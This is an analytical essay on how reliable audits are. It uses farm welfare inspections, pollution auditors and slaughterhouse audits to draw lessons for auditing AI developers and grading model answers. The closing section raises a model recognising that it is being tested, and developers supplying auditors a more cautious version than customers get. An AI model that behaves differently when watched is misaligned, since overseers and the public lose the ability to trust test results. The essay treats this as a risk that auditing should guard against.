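| Failures are common | 47 | 47 | 3 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

In the first case, each auditor passes 97 items and fails three. By chance they would both pass an item with probability 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409 and both fail it with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, so p_e is 0.9418. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03. In the second case, each auditor passes half the items, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.44 / 0.5 = 0.88.

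The auditors in the first case failed six items between them, and no two auditors failed the same one. AI audits will often resemble this case because the safety failures that matter are usually rare. Two people grading a model's answers to harmful requests could each report that the safeguard failed 3% of the time, and agree on 94% of the answers, without identifying any of the same failures. A developer trying to fix the failures would get a completely different list from each grader.

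Kappa is unstable when failures are rare. If the auditors in the first case had each failed three items, with one in common, kappa would have been 0.31. With two in common, it would have been 0.66. A test of reliability therefore needs a sample with many failures, even if the audit itself will probably find few.

Some researchers also report PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted to remove the effect of how common the condition is. For a yes-or-no item it equals 2p_o − 1, which is 0.88 in both cases above. PABAK therefore hides the difference between the two cases, which an auditor of rare failures needs to know about.

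### How well farm assessors agree

*Implementing Welfare Quality® in UK assurance schemes* is a useful test because its assessors already inspected farms for a living. Heath and colleagues recruited seven assessors, four from the Soil Association and three from the RSPCA or its Freedom Food scheme, and gave them two days of training in the Welfare Quality protocol. The assessors then met three times, before, during and after a project in which they visited 92 dairy farms, and each time they independently scored about 20 cows.

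The first three columns of figures below give the range of agreement across assessors. The last column gives the lowest and highest share of cows that any assessor scored as affected in the third session.

| Sign | Agreement, session 1 | Agreement, session 2 | Agreement, session 3 | Cows affected, session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one skin lesion | 10–55% | 56–79% | 53–89% | 42–95% |
| Moderate lameness | 44–60% | 76–89% | 64–100% | 25–63% |
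| Dirty udder | 82–95% | 54–100% | 57–100% | 20–89% |
| Very thin | 95–100% | 89–100% | 80–100% | 6–38% |
| Diarrhoea | 94–100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Even in the third session, one assessor found lesions on 42% of the cows and another on 95% of the same animals. If these figures had come from two farms, the second would have appeared to have more than twice the rate of lesions. The near-perfect agreement on diarrhoea is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because hardly any cow had it. Heath and colleagues noted that agreement tended to be higher for rare conditions, which is expected when percentage agreement isn't corrected for chance.

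Studies that report kappa have found mixed levels of agreement. In *Assessing the Validity of Animal-Based Indicators of Sheep Health and Welfare* (Phythian, Michalopoulou and Duncan, 2019), eight vets and students examined 1,158 sheep on 38 farms in England and Wales. Two or three of them attended each farm, and the vet who had trained the others saw every sheep. The study set 0.40 as the lowest acceptable kappa. Agreement was acceptable for joint swellings (0.77), tail length (0.71), dirt on the belly (0.62), dental problems (0.50), skin lesions (0.42), lameness and mastitis. It was just below the threshold for injuries and wounds (0.38) and for dirt around the tail.

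The trainer found swollen joints in only 12 of the sheep, so the best result in the study depends on very few affected animals. Phythian and colleagues did not calculate kappa for conditions that affected fewer than 1% of the sheep, such as maggots in the skin. They had tried to recruit flocks under official inspection, where they expected to find more serious problems, but none took part. As a result, the evidence on reliability is thinnest for the conditions an inspector would most want to catch.

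Friedrich, Krieter and colleagues (2020), in *Interobserver reliability of measures of the Welfare Quality® animal welfare assessment protocol*, studied two observers who made 40 joint visits to nine German pig farms. The table gives some of their results for sows, with percentages calculated from the published adjusted kappas.

| Sign | Scores by each observer | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
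| Lameness | 2,636 | 99.5% | 0.61 |
| Infection of the womb | 559 | 95.5% | 0.61 |
| Wounds on the body | 5,240 | 93% | 0.48 |
| Manure on the body | 5,285 | 95% | 0.33 |
| Swellings on the legs (bursitis) | 5,285 | 65% | 0.34 |
| Shoulder sores | 140 | 65% | 0.31 |

Manure and leg swellings have almost the same kappa, although the observers agreed on 95% of sows for manure and 65% for leg swellings. Few sows were dirty, so the observers could agree on nearly all sows and still often disagree about which ones were dirty. Leg swellings were common, and the observers judged them differently. A rare condition does not always have a low kappa. Very few sows were lame, but the observers mostly picked out the same ones.

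The same observers also rated the mood of the herd on 20 scales, one per adjective. One observer gave the sows an average of 72.5 out of 100 for "indifferent", and the other gave them 36.1. For "content", their ratings had a correlation of −0.51, so the farms where one observer saw more contentment tended to be those where the other saw less. Friedrich and colleagues nevertheless described the method's reliability as good after analysing how each observer's ratings for the different adjectives varied together. The two observers' patterns correlated at about 0.77, which suggests that they used the words in similar ways, for example by treating "calm" and "relaxed" as related. But an auditor also needs observers to give the same farm similar ratings, which these two did not do.

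The study had only two observers, so it cannot show how a whole scheme's assessors would perform, and Friedrich and colleagues call it a case study. The 0.40 threshold is only a convention. It may be adequate for advising a farmer or comparing large groups of farms, but a farmer who could lose a certificate over the result would reasonably expect a higher threshold.

### What training achieved

In the study by Heath and colleagues, agreement on skin lesions rose from 10–55% in the first session to 53–89% in the third. Some of that rise may be due to a change in the standard of comparison. In the first session, the researchers compared each assessor with the experienced trainer. The trainer was absent from the later sessions, so the researchers used the most common score among the assessors instead. Each assessor's own score counted towards that standard. The researchers also left out any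 cow without a clear majority score, which removed some of the most disputed animals. The number of assessors also fell from seven to six and then five. Heath and colleagues accept that it is hard to judge how much the assessors improved.

A larger group of assessors had similar difficulties with pigs. In *A pilot investigation of Farm Assurance assessors' attitude to farm animal welfare*, Mullan, Edwards and colleagues trained 31 farm assurance assessors in three sessions to score pigs for lameness, body and tail lesions, and the need for a hospital pen. After training, the assessors still recorded different levels of these problems in the same pigs, and some agreed with the expert standard much more than others. In a related paper cited by Heath and colleagues, the same researchers judged the agreement after three sessions insufficient.

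Mullan and her colleagues also tested whether the assessors' opinions explained the differences, since someone who thinks of pigs mainly as a source of profit might overlook a wound. They compared the assessors' scores with their answers to an attitude questionnaire and found seven significant correlations out of 98, when about five would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. They concluded that schemes should spend their money on clear protocols, good training and reliability tests, and need not worry much about assessors' attitudes.

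In *Repeated locomotion scoring of a sow herd to measure lameness*, agreement between observers improved with practice until the fifth time they scored the herd. The study also recommends using fewer categories, and the sheep results support this. On a six-point scale of body condition, kappa was 0.46, with most disagreements between the two middle scores. It rose to 0.67 when Phythian and colleagues merged the points into "thin", "fit" and "fat". However, the simpler scale misses smaller changes, which may matter more to a farmer than to an inspector looking for starving animals.

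General experience was a poor substitute for training in the scale. One of the eight sheep observers was an experienced vet who had not attended the training day or worked with sheep in the previous year. The vet consistently scored body condition one point higher than the trainer did, and the kappa between them was 0.06. Two trained students with little experience of sheep reached 0.55 and 0.63. The vet saw only 30 sheep on one farm, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that a scheme should test its assessors instead of relying on their qualifications.

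Heath and colleagues cite a training programme for scoring injuries in dairy cows in which assessors had to pass a test on each measure. The programme reported high agreement. In their own study, Heath and colleagues had to discard all the body condition scores from one assessor, who had already visited seven farms. Catching the problem before the visits would have saved the data and, in a real scheme, protected the farmers from unreliable scores.

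Heath and colleagues point out that assessors tend to work in the same area for a long time, so an unusually lenient one may repeatedly miss problems on the same farms, while an unusually strict one may cost farmers money. Red Tractor reduces this risk by letting the same assessor make no more than three consecutive visits to a farm, though this does not make strict and lenient assessors agree.

### When assessors share a bias

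Training can increase agreement among assessors without making their scores more accurate. Phythian and colleagues warn that observers could all misdiagnose a condition in the same way and still produce a high kappa. The Soil Association assessors who recorded far fewer lame cows than research would predict may have agreed with one another very well. To detect a shared error, someone has to compare the scores with better evidence, such as an examination of the cows' feet.

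Auditors who share an expectation can make the same error. Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) showed veterinary students pairs of videos of the same animals, altering one slightly so that the students would not recognise it. They gave the students correct background information for one version and false information for the other. Any consistent difference between the two scores therefore came from what the students believed.

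All three trials produced a bias in the expected direction:

- Students scored cattle as panting harder when they believed the air was 5 °C warmer than it really was.
- They recorded a higher ratio of friendly to hostile contacts between pigs when they believed breeders had selected the pigs for good social behaviour.
- They saw more positive and fewer negative emotions in hens when they believed the farm was organic.

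In the hen trial, the size of the bias was related to the students' own opinions of organic and conventional farming. Pig assessors' attitudes hardly affected their scores, but they scored wounds and lameness against a written protocol, while the students had to judge a hen's emotions, which leaves much more room for opinion. The panting result shows that bias can also affect how people score a visible physical sign. The students were not professional auditors, and more experience might have reduced the bias, but it would not necessarily have removed it.

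Expectations can bias farm audits because the assessor nearly always knows what kind of farm it is. If assessors expect organic cows to be healthier, they may score them more favourably, and the scheme's statistics will then seem to confirm the expectation. Two assessors who share the belief could agree closely even if both are biased. Assessors might also give a better-run farm the benefit of the doubt because its paperwork is tidy, in which case a process measure has influenced an outcome measure.

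The best-known remedy is blinding, or hiding information from assessors that could bias them. In *Opinion of applied ethologists on expectation bias*, Tuyttens, Stadig and colleagues (2016) surveyed animal behaviour scientists before and after a conference session on the problem. Before the session, the scientists rated blinding as the most effective method, but they generally rated such methods lower for feasibility than for effectiveness. They also believed that bias affected their own research less than similar work by their colleagues, which cannot be true of most of them. Asking auditors whether they are biased is therefore a weak safeguard.

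Blinding is often easier in AI tests than on farms. An auditor can remove the developer's and model's names from a set of answers and mix in answers from other companies' models before graders see them, though the graders might still recognise a model's style. Blinding is much harder for interviews and internal documents, where the auditor has to know which company is being audited.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

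Expectation bias is usually unconscious, but an auditor may also have a financial reason to report a good result. The best evidence on this comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a randomised trial of pollution audits conducted with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial involved 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

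Under the existing rules, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and made false reports grounds for losing certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At the average price, auditors often could not have taken all the measurements.

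Duflo and colleagues assigned about half the plants to a new system with four changes:

- **Assignment:** The researchers chose the plant's auditor at random.
- **Payment:** The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- **Backchecks:** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the backchecks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

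They also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but 59% exceeded it in the backchecks. Auditors reported levels just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, for 73% of the plants, but only 19% of the backcheck readings fell in that range.

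These auditors would have done well on a test of agreement, because two auditors who each pass 93% of plants must agree on at least 86% of them. But most of the plants were over the limit, so most of that agreement would have been on false or invented readings.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Duflo and colleagues still found this improvement when they compared reports by the same firm working under both systems at once, so it was not just that better auditors had joined the new system. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, cleaned up.

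The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and backchecks would deter little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients. The changes did not eliminate false reporting. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

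The result is also evidence that objective measures don't protect an audit from false reporting. The concentration of dust in a chimney leaves far less to interpretation than a cow's limp, but auditors can still invent the number. They could falsify a process measure just as easily, for example by ticking a box for staff training without checking the records.

Under the White House accord, each AI developer hires its own external auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat. The head of Schellman proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, which would be useful, but Gujarat already had them before its successful reforms. She also calls for independent review of assessors' work, which is closer to the backchecks included in those reforms.

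Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Bias could be stronger in AI because there are only a few frontier developers, so an auditor that loses one client may lose much of its income. But a false report on a famous company would attract more attention than one on a small textile plant, which could discourage bias. Random assignment would be harder to arrange in AI. The trial could draw on dozens of audit firms able to do the same work, while few organisations can examine a frontier AI developer, and some have commercial ties to the companies.

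Backchecks would be easier to adopt in AI audits for some items than for others. A second team can repeat a sample of attacks on the same version of a model and compare the success rates. No instrument measures the true quality of a company's safety culture, so a second auditor's assessment could reveal disagreement but not which auditor was right.

### Raters of AI companies

No published study appears to have had two teams independently audit the same AI developer. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who use public documents to score companies, mostly on process measures. If process measures are as clear-cut as farm inspectors found them, these researchers should find it relatively easy to agree on scores.

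The best figures on agreement come from an index of how much AI developers disclose. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), two researchers independently scored 13 companies on 100 indicators each and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Agreement was 85.3% in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and 85.2% in the first edition. The researchers settled their disagreements by discussion.

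The indices report agreement between scorers as raw percentages, without a kappa. If the 2025 scorers each awarded a point about half the time, 89.4% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.79, which is very good. If they each awarded one nine times out of ten, kappa would be only 0.41. Publishing the full table of both researchers' scores would let readers calculate the actual kappa.

The 138 disagreements in 2025 amount to about 11 indicators per company. The companies then received their draft scores, and on average they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 19 indicators. This step can remove mistakes, because a company knows its documents best. But a company has more reason to challenge a score that is too low than one that is too high, so the corrections could push scores upwards.

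Raters of AI safety frameworks have published less about how reliable their ratings are. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed grades from A to F on seven criteria but did not apply them to any company, so it provides no data on whether two graders would give the same grade. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria in four areas. One researcher first scored three of the areas, and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements were left.

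Stelling and colleagues give no figure for agreement in their account of the method, and their procedure could not easily have produced one. Reviewers who can see the first score are likely to stay close to it, so their acceptance is weaker evidence than an independent second score. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp. They did publish the reasons for all 780 scores, so outsiders can score the same frameworks and measure the agreement themselves.

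Without such a figure, small differences in the ranking mean little. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and a different scorer might easily have reversed their order. The gap between Anthropic at 34% and Cohere at 8% is much less likely to be due to the choice of scorer.

Two other indices rank Google DeepMind above Meta, reversing the order found by Stelling and colleagues. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, also rated Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only what each framework commits the company to do, while the other indices also counted safety research and the documents that accompany new models. The scores differ because they measure different things, as with the Dutch welfare protocols, so better training of the scorers would not remove the disagreement.

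Stelling and colleagues work or have worked for SaferAI, which also helped write the framework of G42, a developer based in Abu Dhabi. They disclose this connection. G42 came third of the 12, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It may have scored well because SaferAI gave it good advice. But the scorers and the advisers probably had the same idea of what a good framework contains. Scorers with no link to G42 could rule out this shared bias, but two scorers from SaferAI could not, even if they agreed completely.

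A yes-or-no format does not guarantee agreement. Wang and colleagues divided the 2023 White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions to make scoring less subjective, and developed more specific criteria when scorers disagreed. Some questions were vague because the pledges were, such as whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. Two careful people could answer that differently from the same evidence. Even official inspectors can disagree about a legal duty, as city and state inspectors did when they checked compliance with New York's hiring-tool law.

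How reliably auditors agree on a measure depends more on how precisely it specifies what to look for than on whether it is process-based or outcome-based. Two auditors will agree on whether a company published a framework by a certain date, and on whether a pig has a tail. They are more likely to disagree on whether the framework is adequate or the pig is content.

### Graders of AI answers

Outcome measures in AI often depend on someone's judgement of what a model wrote. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses to people with mental health problems. The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses rather than from disagreement between raters or error.

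Pooled reliability for a single rater was 0.269, meaning that about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the responses. Reliability was below 0.40, the study's threshold for poor reliability, on every aspect the experts rated. It was lowest, at 0.087, for whether the model kept to proper boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers, one of the aspects most relevant to safety. The experts also disagreed most about the highest-stakes items.

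The experts disagreed systematically because they held different views of what an AI should do for someone in distress, and each applied those views fairly consistently. Averaging several raters is a common remedy for disagreement. By the standard formula, averaging about 11 raters like these would raise the reliability of the average to 0.8, but the resulting score, though stable, might not match any expert's standard. More training would help only if whoever sets the rules of the audit first decided which standard the raters should use.

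With only three raters, the exact figures could be quite different for another panel. Mental health may also be an unusually contested subject.

AI models now do much of this grading because they are faster and cheaper than people, but their ratings can differ even more than the experts' did. Among the automated scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared, the two furthest apart rated 97% and 12% of the answers unsafe. These two could have agreed on at most 15% of the answers, with both rating 12% unsafe and 3% safe. Even then, kappa would be about 0.01.

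Using a single AI grader for every company avoids this disagreement, but all the results then share that grader's errors. If it tends to miss harmful advice written in a polite tone, it will do so in every audit, and the scores will still look consistent. Auditors can look for such errors by having people grade a sample of the answers without seeing the AI's grades. The sample should include many answers that the AI passed, because any failures it missed will be among them. It should also contain enough real failures for kappa to be informative.

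Comparing an AI grader with human graders is more informative when the humans agree with each other. If two humans reach a kappa of 0.9 with each other but the AI reaches only 0.5 with each of them, the AI is probably grading poorly. If the humans reach only 0.3, a similar kappa for the AI does not show whether it grades well, because there is no settled human answer to compare it with.

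## How auditing an outcome changes it

Auditors can agree perfectly on a score and still learn little from it if the business changed its behaviour for the audit. Premise 4, that auditing an outcome does not spoil it as a measure, concerns this risk.

A business that knows what the auditor will count can improve the real condition, which is the purpose of the audit. It can also improve the count at the expense of something nobody counts, or behave well only while the auditor is watching. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. American slaughterhouses provide evidence of all three responses.

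### The restaurant audits

In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) asked Temple Grandin, who also tested vocalisation as a welfare indicator, for a more objective way to judge slaughterhouses than an expert's opinion. She devised five measures. An auditor watches about 100 animals and answers yes or no for each one. The American Meat Institute, a trade association, adopted the system as a voluntary standard. To pass, a beef plant has to meet all five limits:

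- **Stunning:** workers stun at least 95% of cattle with the first shot of a captive-bolt gun, which should make the animal unconscious.
- **Insensibility:** every animal is unconscious before workers hoist it onto the rail.
- **Vocalisation:** no more than 3% of cattle moo or bellow in the stunning box or on the way in (5% if a device holds the head).
- **Falls:** no more than 1% fall.
- **Electric goads:** workers use a goad on no more than 25%.

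A plant also fails if the auditor sees an act of abuse, such as beating an animal or dragging one that cannot walk. Grandin modelled the system on food safety checks that use a few critical points to detect many faults. A low stunning score, for example, may result from a worn gun, an untrained worker or agitated cattle.

*Maintenance of good animal welfare standards in beef slaughter plants* (Grandin, 2005) reports that McDonald's began auditing its suppliers against these measures in 1999, and that Wendy's and Burger King had joined by 2001. McDonald's bought beef from about 90% of the country's large and medium-sized plants. Plant managers did not take the audits seriously until McDonald's removed a very large plant from its list of approved suppliers. Grandin's 2006 review gives the results for beef.

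| Measure | 1996 survey | 1999 audits | 2003 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants scored for stunning | 10 | 41 | 50 |
| Average share of cattle stunned with the first shot | 89.5% | 96.2% | 98.6% |
| Share at the worst plant | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Plants that met the stunning limit | 30% | 90% | 98% |
| Average share of cattle that vocalised | 8% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Plants that met the 3% vocalisation limit | 33% | 71% | 86% |

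Pork plants started out better and improved less. The share that met the limit on goads was 79% in both 2000 and 2003.

Most of the changes were cheap. Only two of the 50 beef and 24 pork plants had to buy major equipment to pass the audit. The others trained their workers, serviced their stunning guns, moved lamps that made cattle balk and put up shields to hide people from approaching animals. A non-slip floor for a stunning box usually cost between $200 and $3,000. One plant installed such a floor, added a lamp and rubber stops on the gates, and made a small hole in the entry door at eye level. The share of cattle stunned on the first shot rose from 93% to 97%, and the share that workers goaded fell from 31% to 7%.

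These repairs are evidence that some of the improvement was real, because a non-slip floor helps the cattle whether or not an auditor is present. Training and careful handling don't provide the same evidence, because workers can follow the rules one day and ignore them the next.

### How much of the improvement was due to the audits

The 1996 survey covered only ten beef plants. If they were a random sample, the true share of plants that met the stunning limit could have been from about 7% to 65%. Even the top of that range is well below 90%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the ten plants may not have been typical of those that McDonald's later audited.

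The fall in vocalisation is less certain. Grandin measured it at only six plants in 1996. At one of them, about a third of the cattle vocalised because a restraining device was too short for large animals. The other five plants averaged about 3%, not far above the 2.4% recorded in 1999.

There was no control group of unaudited plants. The nearest substitute is four beef plants that joined the restaurant audits in 2002. Three failed, and one stunned only 19% of its cattle with the first shot because it had a broken gun and an untrained operator. This suggests that plants outside the audits had not all improved on their own. But four plants is a very small sample, and Grandin notes that newcomers often fail because they do not know what to expect.

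USDA also increased its enforcement of the slaughter law, hiring 18 vets for this work in 2002. That may have helped maintain standards, but it came too late to explain the higher scores of 1999.

Grandin designed the system, trained the auditors and analysed the results, so she had an interest in its success. The first auditors were not fully independent either, because they worked for the companies that supplied the restaurants' hamburger patties (Grandin, 2012, *Developing measures to audit welfare of cattle and pigs at slaughter*). Some customers saw this as a conflict of interest, and the restaurants had moved to outside auditing firms by 2005.

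Her 2005 paper also shows little further progress in the first years after 1999.

| Average share of cattle | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stunned with the first shot | 96.2% | 98.9% | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| Vocalised | 2.4% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Moved with an electric goad | 28.6% | 19.9% | 17.1% | 21.3% |

The paper prints its four figures for stunning a second time, as the averages for plants that work at different speeds, so at least one of the two sets is probably a mistake. The other two rows show no steady improvement after 2000 either.

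Grandin presents the plateau as a success because the plants had kept their gains from 1999. One would also expect a pass mark to produce a plateau, since a plant that stuns 97% of its cattle with the first shot gains nothing from the restaurant by reaching 99%. Some plants did eventually improve further. In 2010, all 30 beef plants in the stunning data passed, and 77% of them scored at least 99%.

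### Beating cattle to improve a score

Some workers wanted a good audit score for electric goad use, so they beat stubborn animals when they should have used a goad. The score improved, but those animals were treated worse.

Under the definitions used here, goad use is a process measure because it records which tool the worker used, although Grandin groups it with the outcomes. A worker could therefore lower the score by hitting the animal instead, without sparing it any pain. The vocalisation score is harder to improve this way, since an animal may well bellow when hit.

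The meat institute's standard allows for the problem by letting workers use electric prods on up to a quarter of the animals. Grandin (2012), in *Auditing animal welfare and making practical improvements*, argues against a complete ban because she has often seen people hit a stubborn animal hard or poke it in sensitive places instead. She thinks a short shock is better than a hard twist of the tail. The rule that beating means automatic failure should also discourage the substitution, at least when the auditor can see it.

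A generous limit no longer separates good plants from mediocre ones once every plant can meet it. By 2010, every audited plant met the 25% limit, and 81% of the beef plants used goads on no more than 5% of their cattle. Grandin accepts that some limits may need revision.

She also gives a less principled reason for one of these limits. In plants that stun pigs in groups with carbon dioxide, workers rarely need a goad, and 11 of 14 such plants did not use one during their 2010 audits. The limit for these plants is still 5%, partly because some members of the committee that set it came from plants that had failed to reach zero. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a limit above zero was set to protect the animals from something worse or to keep companies from failing the audit.

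### Scoring without a pass mark

Some British farm schemes tried outcome scores with much less at stake. The RSPCA, the Soil Association and the University of Bristol added these scores to the schemes' routine visits in a project called AssureWel. From 2011, assessors examined 50 hens on each cage-free egg farm for missing feathers, which are usually a sign of pecking by other hens.

The schemes set no limit on feather loss, partly because 50 birds were too few to judge a farm with confidence. Assessors told farmers how their flock had scored, and later how it compared with others. Assessors were also encouraged to consider offering advice to the worst quarter of farms. *Animal welfare initiatives improve feather cover of cage-free laying hens* (Mullan, Szmaragd and colleagues, 2016) compares 830 farms in the first year with 743 in the second.

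| Part of the hen | Any feather loss, year 1 | Any feather loss, year 2 | Severe loss, year 1 | Severe loss, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck | 31.8% | 20.8% | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Back and vent | 33.1% | 22.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% |

Feather loss also fell significantly on the 329 farms that assessors visited in both years, so a change in which farms took part does not explain the result. The cause is still unclear because egg companies were running their own campaigns against feather pecking. The government was also considering a ban on beak trimming, which gave farmers another reason to control pecking.

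In the second year, 59% of farmers said they had made changes to improve welfare. But Mullan and colleagues found that only one kind of change, adding things for hens to peck at, was associated with a larger fall in feather loss, and only on the head and neck. Farmers may not have mentioned the changes that worked, or the researchers' categories may have been too broad.

Later figures for dairy cows also suggest improvement. The University of Bristol's *Welfare outcome measures and enhanced management have improved farm animal welfare* reports that lameness fell by 28% between 2014 and 2018, and the share of dirty cows fell by 64%. The university wrote this account to show the impact of its research, and the figures come from the project's unpublished data. As with Red Tractor's earlier figures, assessors probably missed many lame cows, so the fall in lameness may reflect healthier feet,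 more lenient scoring or both.

With no certificate at stake, farmers had less reason to hide a bad flock or dispute the score. They also had less reason to act on a bad score than a slaughterhouse that could lose McDonald's as a customer. Neither set of data shows how the same business would respond to both approaches.

### Good audits at a plant that abused cattle

In autumn 2007, an undercover investigator for the Humane Society of the United States filmed workers at the Westland/Hallmark slaughterhouse in Chino, California. The workers gave electric shocks to cows that could not stand, sprayed them with high-pressure hoses and rammed them with a forklift. After the society released the video in January 2008, the company recalled 143 million pounds of beef, then the largest meat recall in American history.

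The company's president told Congress that the plant had passed 17 external audits and a dozen internal ones in 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Panel grills meatpacking chief on beef recall at Chino plant*. Brasher, a reporter for the *Des Moines Register*, describes two of the external audits, which took place within days of the filming. On 13 and 14 November, an auditor from HACCP Consulting Group praised the plant's humane handling programme. A week later, the auditing firm Silliker gave the plant 106 points out of 110, including full marks for the condition of the cattle and for their treatment in the pens.

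HACCP Consulting Group had arranged its visit with the company in advance. The Humane Society's president told Brasher that managers gave cattle handlers an hour-long lecture on proper handling the day before the visit. The investigator, who worked there at the time, similarly told congressional staff that managers had instructed workers not to handle animals inhumanely in front of the inspectors, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Severe gaps in USDA oversight of Westland/Hallmark plant* (2008).

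A USDA vet had also found no breaches in May 2007. In her report, which the committee's staff attached to their memo, she wrote that workers used the electric prod on nine of 100 cattle near the stunning box. That was much less than at the previous visit, in 2005, when the department had recorded excessive prodding. Between the two visits, the company added lights, rebuilt the unloading ramp and narrowed the entrance to the race, the passage that leads to the stunning box.

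After a bad result, Hallmark made simple repairs and scored better, as plants typically did in the successful restaurant audits. But the investigator said that workers routinely used prods that autumn. The restaurant auditors also collected their early data in person, so their figures cannot show how workers behaved after the auditors left.

The process evidence was no more reliable. Managers told the vet that everyone who handled livestock had training at least monthly and signed an attendance sheet. The investigator said his training had consisted of a manager going through a handbook with him for about five minutes. The company later produced records to show that he had been trained, which the Humane Society disputed.

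In *Surviving an Animal-Welfare Audit* (Wray, 2008), Grandin says that Hallmark was not in a strong customer audit system and that such abuse does not happen at plants that large buyers audit regularly. She may be partly right, because Hallmark had no customer like McDonald's watching it closely. But undercover filming had not covered every plant with such a customer, and Silliker had used a scoring system common throughout the industry.

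USDA's inspector general later visited ten similar plants and saw no systemic inhumane handling. In *Evaluation of FSIS Management Controls Over Pre-Slaughter Activities*, the inspector general concluded that the events at Hallmark were not a systemic failure of inspection, but acknowledged that violations can go undetected because inspectors do not watch every area all the time. The inspector general's staff had the same problem as the auditors, because workers could see them too.

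### Visits without warning

An obvious remedy is for auditors to arrive unannounced. The largest recent test of this on farms followed a dispute over RSPCA Assured, the scheme formerly called Freedom Food. Campaigners had filmed welfare problems at about 40 farms, according to The Scottish Farmer, and the RSPCA ordered a review. Assessors completed unannounced visits to 200 of 225 randomly chosen member farms.

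Pig World reports that 93% of these farms had fewer than five breaches, out of at least 500 standards for each species. The farms had 294 breaches in total, about 1.5 each, and many were minor or administrative. FarmingUK's *RSPCA Assured to 'significantly' boost unannounced visits to farms* reports that the review found these results consistent with those of the scheme's standard visits. Crowe, the firm that carried out the review, had a third party make some of the visits and sent its own staff to observe others so that the review would be more independent.

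This is some evidence that advance notice does not greatly distort the results of farm visits. The campaigners could still be right, because they chose which farms to film and could record what happened when no visitor was there. Even an unannounced assessor sees only part of one day, with people who know why the assessor has come.

The effect of advance notice should also depend on the measure. With a few days' notice, a farmer can send the worst animals away but cannot regrow a hen's feathers or heal a cow's ulcerated hock. Even a surprise visit may fail to catch rough handling, because a worker can put down an electric prod in a second. Grandin told Brasher that supervisors have plenty of time to warn workers once an auditor enters the gate.

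### Remote video auditing

Grandin recommended cameras instead, and Hallmark's president said he wished he had installed them after the 2005 citation. In remote video auditing, staff of an outside company watch footage over the internet and score the same measures as a visiting auditor would. They choose the times at random, so workers do not know when someone is watching. According to Grandin, 23 slaughterhouses had such a system by 2012.

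Video auditing needs an outside reviewer. In *Cameras, auditing programs have helped humane handling* (Halladay, 2017), Grandin recalls that some plants installed cameras about 20 years earlier but stopped looking at the footage when the novelty wore off. Arrowsight, the main supplier, reviews at least 20 minutes of every shift and reports problems to the plant's managers and its parent company's head office. Its chief executive estimated that plants using its service produced 57% of the beef in the United States and Canada.

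A reviewer who watches a random 20 minutes of an eight-hour shift sees about 4% of it and would probably miss a single beating. If a worker beat an animal once every shift, the reviewer would have roughly a 70% chance of seeing at least one beating within 30 shifts. Random review is therefore much better at detecting habits than isolated acts. It may also prevent some of both, because workers who could be watched at any moment have a reason to behave well all the time.

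There is little independent evidence of how well video auditing works. The National Provisioner, a trade magazine, says that plants with the system handled and stunned animals more consistently. The *2015 Animal Welfare and Humane Slaughter Audits* credit better scores to video auditing, government oversight and customer audits, without separating their effects. Grandin is also a consultant to Arrowsight, according to Meat+Poultry. A stronger test would compare scores from the footage with those from a visiting auditor at the same plant in the same month. If the visitor's scores were consistently better, the gap would show how much workers changed their behaviour for the visit.

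### When the model recognises the test

Testing an AI model is like an announced farm visit in that the developer usually knows about the test and could give the auditor a more cautious version of the model than its customers use. An auditor can guard against this by checking that the model and its settings match what customers use, or by testing the public service through an ordinary account.

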